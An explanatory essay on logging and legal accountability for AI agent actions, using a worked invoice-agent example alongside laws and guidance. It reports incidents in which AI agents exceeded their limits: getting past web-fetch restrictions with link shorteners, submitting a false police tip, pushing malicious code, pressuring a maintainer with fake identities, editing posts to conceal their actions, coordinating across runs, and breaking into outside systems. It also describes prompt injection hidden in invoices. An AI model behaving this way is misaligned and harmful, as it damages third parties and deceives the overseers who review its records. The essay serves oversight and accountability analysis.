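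OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, can fill part of this gap. Its traces give every step of a job a shared identifier, and its naming conventions cover model calls, agent runs and tool executions. A trace of the invoice session could connect the sub-agent's reading to the main agent's email. The company would still have to attach the mandate, the rule results and the manager's approval to the trace. If it keeps only a sample of its traces to save money, as is common in performance monitoring, it may have no trace of the disputed session.

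Proposals for stricter records differ on what should happen when logging fails. Shaw describes several individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, none of which is an adopted standard. One requires a record before any high-risk action. Another requires the system to mark an approval as used before it releases the permission. Under a third, software that only observes an agent should generally let the action proceed when logging fails. These differences make sense because stopping a payment that nobody can record is easier to justify than stopping an agent from summarising a public document.

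Existing tools often accept some loss of records. Open Policy Agent, a policy engine that Oathpost uses, holds its decision logs in memory before uploading them and drops the oldest entries if the buffer fills up. Shaw also cites a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. A company that relies on such a log should at least compare its entry count with the accounting system's, because the log won't necessarily show that entries are missing.

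### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the site's form as if it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and was not forwarded to the police.

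In a separate case, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping after filling them in. Nothing in the task seems to have effectively prevented this. Sending a form matters little on a test page, but a great deal on a site where real people report crimes.

Nobody chose the police website for the exercise, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the actions it reports as unintended. The closest thing to approval was the decision to run this kind of exercise on live websites, which covered a class of actions nobody had seen.

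The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also gives. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been all along, but they had no way to connect it to an AI agent until Anthropic told them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the department's complaint that months passed before it was told.

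Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. Most were examples of what it calls persistence, where the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. In some, the model used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. A log of only the requested addresses would contain the short link but not the page it led to, which is another reason to record an action's actual effect. Goli similarly says that a blocked request shouldn't turn into a search for another route without anyone being able to see the change.

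Anthropic has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access is easier to rely on because it works even if the training doesn't.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the other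 was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An investigator who had only the edited posts would have started from a false record.

AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so it could measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to keep away from outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. The sandbox kept the agents inside the test machines, as designed, but nothing limited how they could use the internet connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope, although agents misbehaved in runs with correct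 instructions too.

Nobody at AISI approved these actions. The only person in a position to approve the malicious code was the project's maintainer, who refused it.

AISI's security team discovered the problem on July 28, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert review, and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. The records were therefore good enough to reconstruct what happened, but nobody was watching them during the test. AISI says it is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

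Comparing runs showed that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents had found and used them. The record of a later run alone would show an agent using an account but not where the account came from. Goli describes the same problem on a larger scale in OpenAI's July incident, in which agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

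Even with full transcripts, AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. A session record can establish what an agent did and under whose authority, but it may never establish what the agent understood at the time.

### Finding the right sessions afterwards

A complete archive is of limited use if nobody can tell which sessions to examine. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, the environment was connected to the internet by mistake, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, so a record of the scope copied from them would have been wrong.

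Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from sessions in which it thought the model could have accessed the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set of sessions with internet access that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

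The wider search is fairly reassuring, though it relied on a model to judge the behaviour of related models. The search would have been much smaller if each session's record had included the agent's network access as measured by the environment, rather than as stated in the instructions. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to log the permissions the accounting system enforced, since a copy of the mandate shows only what somebody intended.

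### How long to keep the record

The incidents give some idea of how long a record needs to last. Goli describes one case in the table, in which an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | From July 25 | AISI, July 28 | 3 days |
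| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | The police, October 7 | 81 days |
| Australian portal | June 18 | Services Australia, September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | At least 6 months |

A log deleted after 30 days, as OpenAI's stored responses are by default, would have been useless in three of these four cases. Even the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems might have been too short for the last one. A company that audits its books once a year should probably keep records of ledger entries until the audit is finished.

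Keeping logs for a long time creates confidentiality and privacy risks as well as storage costs. If every entry contains a copy of the data that prompted the action, the log of the invoice session holds several companies' confidential contracts. Anyone who can read the log can read those contracts, so the rate could also leak from the log. The log may also contain employees' messages and a detailed history of what each person asked for.

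The company can store references and hashes in the log and leave the documents where they are. An investigator can then confirm that a contract is the one the agent read, but can't recover the contract from its hash if someone has deleted it. Hashes also give weak protection to short values such as salaries, because somebody could hash every plausible figure and look for a match.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, so a company that must erase someone's personal data would damage the evidence about everything that followed. The company can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only a hash in the chain, ideally a hash of the text combined with a random value. It can then delete the text and the random value without breaking any links.

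Neely and Goli both argue that the detail of records should match the stakes. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but not for one that spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises a customer. In the invoice session, the ledger entries and the email would therefore need more than a chat log. The company could keep the full context for those three steps, under restricted access, so that an investigator could rerun the model. For each document the agent reads, it would usually be enough to record the identifier, the sensitivity and the time. Those records would still show that the sub-agent had opened a competitor's contract before the email was sent.

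## Who is accountable for what a session does

Session records can show how a freight company's confidential rate leaked, but not who owes that company an explanation or compensation. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. The agent isn't a legal person, so someone else has to be accountable, and even in the short invoice session there are six candidates.

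### The parties and what each can know

| Party | In the invoice session | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who gave the task | The finance manager | The wording of the request and the decision to stop | What the task was for, but few of the steps |
| Approver | The finance manager again | A yes or no to the task and the email | What the screen showed |
| Deployer | The manager's company | Permissions, limits, reviewers and records | The whole session, if it kept the records |
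| Agent's vendor | The firm that sells the agent software | The loop, the default settings and the approval screen | The product's known faults, and customers' sessions if it hosts them |
| Model developer | The firm that trained the model | Training and the model's own safeguards | Test results, but little about this company's rules |
| Tool operators | The firms that run the accounting and mail systems | Which requests their services accept | The requests they received, but not always the task behind them |

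One organisation can have several of these roles. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes model providers from agent providers, which sell either a new service or an agent built on top of existing software. When a company uses Claude Code, Anthropic is both the model provider and the agent provider.

The party that could have prevented a mistake often isn't the one that could have noticed it. The model developer influenced how the model reads an invoice but has probably never seen the $500 limit. The manager knows the limit but can't inspect the model. The European technology policy think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem and adds that an agent's unpredictability makes it hard to prove that anyone could have prevented the harm.

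### Four positions on who should answer

The simplest rule is that the person who approved the task is accountable for it. The Mission draft suits this rule because its record can name only one approver. People who expect to explain a decision also have a reason to read the request carefully. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, while an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone.

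But an approver may be blamed for something no approver could have prevented. Kaptein and colleagues note that a violation may happen before the request for approval arrives, and that an attacker can lead an agent to that request through a series of harmless-looking steps. If the sub-agent had attached the wrong contract and the screen showed only the email's text, the finance manager could have read every word and still approved the leak. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The company also decides how many requests the manager has to review, so approval fatigue is partly its fault. It seems fair to hold approvers responsible only for what they could see and had time to read.

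Many people would hold the deployer accountable for everything the agent does under the deployer's authority. An employer is already liable for much of what its employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The deployer chooses to use the agent, sets its permissions and benefits from its work. An outsider who suffers a loss also usually knows which company to contact.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should always pay for harm their agents cause, or only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. In one case it reports, an Australian user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place. Nothing in the request was wrongful, so a rule based on the user's precautions might leave the person who lost the place with no claim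 against the user.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* takes the strict view and extends it to criminal liability for companies. It holds whoever runs the model responsible. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be responsible for the model's actions. The proposal seems to treat running a model and deploying it as the same thing, but for many business agents they are different. The invoice company deploys the agent, while the model probably runs on a developer's or cloud provider's servers. Read literally, the proposal would make that developer or provider responsible for a bookkeeping task it knew nothing about.

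A rule that holds only the deployer accountable also makes companies pay for faults they can't detect. A large bank may be able to negotiate compensation from its software supplier, but a small business usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

A third approach is to hold liable whoever controlled the step that failed. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that we can reject an AI's autonomy as an excuse without treating every harm as the act of a single party. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is a precedent. According to interface, it moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. Liability then falls on a party that can fix the problem.

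But control is hard to prove. In the rate leak, the company gave the sub-agent access to several contracts, the vendor designed an approval screen that left out attachments, and the model selected the wrong file. Any of them could have prevented the leak. The outsider would have to work out each one's part from records the defendants hold.

The last position is that developers should share liability for defects. Thousands of companies may use the same model, and none of them can retrain it, so the developer can fix a fault far more cheaply than its customers can work around it. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the US law firm FKKS, predicts claims that vendors failed to warn customers about security risks or about agents entering other organisations' systems.

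It is less clear when a wrong action proves that a model is defective. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, starts from the observation that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable. A model that misreads one invoice in 10,000 may make fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaced. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

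These positions conflict less if compensating the outsider and dividing the cost are separate steps. The deployer could first pay the freight company whose rate leaked, then recover part of the money from the vendor or developer according to what each controlled. The finance manager would owe the company an explanation, but would be at fault only for ignoring something visible. This protects outsiders well, but deployers could still lose money because a supplier's contract may limit how much they can recover.

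### Contracts made by software

Contract law has dealt with automated systems for decades. Under section 14 of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it. The drafters anticipated that such agents might one day act autonomously and not just automatically.

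If the invoice agent accepted the vendor's offer by email to settle the overcharge for $600, the company would probably be bound by the settlement, whether or not the manager had read the offer. A ledger entry, by contrast, changes the company's own books and doesn't by itself make an agreement with anyone.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A vendor that hid an instruction to the system in an invoice would therefore have trouble enforcing the resulting deal. The model law applies only in countries that enact it.

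Courts sometimes need to know what a party was thinking, which is hard to determine when software made the decision. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, since the software only followed its program. That approach works less well for an AI agent, because no programmer decided that it should write to a particular vendor.

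### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a February 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said customers couldn't apply after they had travelled, and Air Canada refused his refund request.

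Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

This ruling gives limited support for holding the deployer accountable to outsiders. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care, so it didn't impose liability without fault. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned one wrong answer from a chatbot that took no actions. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether a software supplier should share the cost.

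A California statute has since ruled out a broader version of Air Canada's argument. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). They can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that somebody else was partly at fault, so the statute leaves open how a court should divide liability among the six parties. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing agents' actions before harm forces courts to improvise.

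### EU AI Act duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk and distinguishes providers from deployers. *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the Act's record-keeping rule, defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The invoice company is therefore a deployer, and the finance manager is its employee. If the company built its own agent, it could also be a provider.

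For high-risk systems, European Commission's *Article 26* lists what deployers must do:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it
- tell the provider immediately about any serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities
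- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

The oversight duty falls on the company, not the individual reviewer. If a company gave one untrained employee 200 approval requests a day, the employee's mistakes could be evidence that the company had broken the rule. This answers part of the objection to blaming the approver.

The logging duty has a gap for hosted agents. Deployers only have to keep logs "under their control", so a deployer may have little to keep if the vendor stores the session history. Article 19 places a similar six-month duty on providers for the logs they control. A freight company looking for evidence might still need to ask both the deployer and the provider.

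None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the duties would take effect in August, but the EU then amended the Act to delay them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

| Rules | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| The original eight prohibited practices | In force since February 2, 2025 |
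| Duties for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| New prohibitions added by the amendment | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | From August 2, 2028 |

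After the amendment, deployers must still assign competent people to oversight, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

The invoice agent probably won't be covered even in 2027. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, sorting job applications, credit scoring and biometric identification among the high-risk uses. Matching freight invoices to payments isn't similar to any of these. The agent might be covered if the company used it to evaluate its accounts staff. Article 50 already applies, and it generally requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That might cover an agent that writes to a vendor's employees, but it doesn't determine who pays for a mistake.

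Companies that build high-risk agents also have little technical guidance so far. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The European Commission's official text of *Article 12* requires systems to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. It doesn't mention mandates or running totals, and it requires the names of human reviewers only for certain biometric systems. A log could probably satisfy Article 12 and still leave out most of what someone investigating the invoice session would need.

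### Defective software

The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. At EU level, that leaves mainly the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that the directive classifies AI and other software as products subject to strict liability if they are defective. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

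The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, so an agent the company installed in October would normally fall under the older rules. A substantially modified product can count as new, which may matter for agents that vendors keep updating.

Some of its rules fit agents well. If a defective model makes the finished agent defective, the model's developer and the agent's manufacturer can both be liable, each for the full amount. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. A vendor that deleted its session logs could therefore be worse off than one whose logs contained embarrassing details.

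However, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A person whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim. The invoice company couldn't recover $19,600 in wrong ledger entries this way, and neither could a freight company whose confidential rate leaked. Both would have to rely on contracts or national law.

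### Guidance on agents from governments

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary, and it advises organisations to do four things:

1. Assess the risks in advance and limit what agents can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls throughout an agent's life.
4. Help end users act responsibly.

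Under the framework's second heading, organisations should divide responsibilities among their own teams and outside suppliers, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action. The framework also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system that has worked well before. This approach is more useful than naming one approver because it makes the organisation check whether its approvals work, but it can't determine who must compensate an outsider for harm.

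The UK's data protection regulator has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Neely's *AI agents* (2026) quotes a director at the regulator as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator hasn't found anyone in breach. It has asked for evidence to help write guidance and a statutory code on agents. It also acknowledges that some ways of training models are hard to reconcile with current data protection law.

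*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australia's Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on August 20, 2026. The committee delivered its final report on November 24. In Recommendation 22, as Neely summarises it, the committee said legal frameworks must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible.

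This gives a sensible starting point, which is to ask who would have been responsible if a person had done the work. The answer is fairly clear for a wrong ledger entry, but less clear for something no bookkeeper would do, such as posting 40 wrong entries in under a minute. The summary's phrase "humans or companies" also leaves open whether the finance manager or the employer is responsible.

The recommendation isn't law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the government must now consider more than 40 recommendations, including one for an AI safety regulator. The government is already moving towards one, after an AI system opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a rapid review suggested possible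 changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful AI conduct. Those changes would go well beyond requiring compensation.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a federal framework for consumer-facing agents. The act probably wouldn't cover an agent that a company uses for its own accounts.

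### Four disputes over the invoices

The four positions give different answers when the invoice session goes wrong in different ways.

| What went wrong | The approver answers | The deployer answers | Liability follows control | Developers answer for defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $480 entry corrects the wrong invoice | The manager, who never saw the entry | The company | Mostly the company, which allowed small entries without review | Only if the error reflects a defect |
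| A $2,000 limit on the total fails | The manager, who approved the correct limit | The company | The company for a bad setting, or the policy engine's supplier for a bug | The supplier, for a bug |
| An invoice contains a malicious instruction | The manager, who approved the email | The company | The attacker, then whoever left the agent exposed | The vendor or developer, if its safeguards were inadequate |
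| The agent posts an entry after revocation | Nobody clearly, since the manager had withdrawn approval | The company | Whoever allowed the old token to keep working | The vendor, if it had promised an immediate stop |

Suppose the $480 entry is wrong but within the agent's limits, and the company relies on it to deduct $480 from a bill it should have paid in full. The freight vendor can demand the $480 under its contract, whether a person or an agent made the mistake. The company would have a harder time recovering anything from the agent's vendor. It would have to show that the vendor broke a promise about accuracy or failed to take reasonable care, and one wrong entry is weak evidence of either.

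Much of the internal dispute would depend on the sub-agent's report. If the report named the right invoice and the main agent posted against another, the fault lies in the posting step. If the report was already wrong, the contracts and invoices the sub-agent read would show whether a careful person could have made the same mistake.

In this case, the company had set a $2,000 limit on the total, but the limit failed and the agent posted 40 entries of $490 each. The last 36, worth $17,640, should have been blocked. As before, the company owes its vendors whatever their contracts require. Its claim against the supplier of the policy engine depends on why the limit failed and what the supplier's contract with the company promised.

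The record of the fifth entry matters most, because that was the first entry the engine should have blocked. It might show that the engine used a broad permission that an administrator had forgotten to remove, which would suggest that the company was at fault. But if the supplier's documentation said that a specific limit always overrides a broad permission, the supplier would be at fault. If the record lists the limit as "not evaluated" because the counter store was down, accountability depends on who chose to let agents continue during an outage.

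A hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent attach a competing freight company's rates to its email. The approval screen shows the manager the text but not the attachment. The attacker is the most blameworthy party, but the freight company may never find the attacker. Its practical claim is against the company running the agent, probably for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If the agreement requires only reasonable care, the company running the agent would have to explain why it gave the agent untrusted invoices, private contracts and an email tool in the same session, when Meta had warned about that combination in 2025.

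The company might in turn have a claim against the vendor for an approval screen that hid the attachment. FKKS expects courts to consider whether companies took reasonable care in selecting an AI vendor, so the company's checks before buying the agent would matter too. The deciding records would be the original invoice, including any invisible text, and an exact copy of what the manager saw. A log entry with only "email approved" would make the manager look far more responsible than they were.

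The manager revokes the agent's mandate at 10:00, but the agent still holds a token that works until 10:04 and uses it to post the $310 entry at 10:03. Inside the company, the entry is unauthorized, and the accounts team can reverse it. An email sent to the vendor in those same three minutes would be harder to take back.

When a human agent's authority ends, the agent's actions can still bind the principal to outsiders who reasonably believe that the authority continues. US courts don't treat software as an agent in this legal sense, but similar reasoning probably applies. The vendor had no way of knowing about the revocation, and the company chose to use the system. So the company would probably have to honour a settlement its agent accepted at 10:03.

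The rest of the dispute would depend on when the manager revoked the mandate, when the server issued the token, and when the accounting system accepted the entry. These times come from different organisations' computers, so a clock that was four minutes wrong could reverse the result. If the vendor disclosed in its documentation that tokens can remain valid for up to five minutes after a revocation, the company would find it hard to blame the vendor for the delay.

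### Single acts and whole sessions

Lawyers don't have a settled unit for judging an agent's work. The tribunal in *Moffatt* looked at one answer. Contract disputes usually concern one agreement, but the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines a transaction as an action or set of actions, which could include a long email exchange between two agents.

Negligence gives a court more room to consider the whole session. Each of the 40 entries of $490 might look like an honest mistake, but a court considering them together can ask why nobody noticed by the tenth. It can also look at decisions made before the session began, such as who set the permissions. The Next Web argues that layers of automation can obscure the human decision at the start but don't erase it, though it says courts have barely begun to apply this idea.

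Some statutes explicitly combine related acts. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states based their criminal laws, lets prosecutors add up the amounts from thefts that were part of one scheme or course of conduct. Under the EU's data protection law, if an organisation breaks several provisions through the same or linked processing operations, its total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. These rules concern people and organisations, but a court could apply them to a company that used an agent to carry out the acts.

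The EU AI Act mostly regulates AI systems over their lifetime rather than session by session. Article 12 comes closest to requiring a session record. It requires logging the start and end of each use, but only for remote biometric identification systems.

A mandate's identifier could help a court decide which acts belong together. If the company ran July, August and September as three sessions under one mandate, the shared identifier would be good evidence that they were one piece of work. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the company chose how to divide the work. A company shouldn't be able to have a pattern of 40 wrong entries treated as unrelated mistakes by splitting one task into many small mandates.
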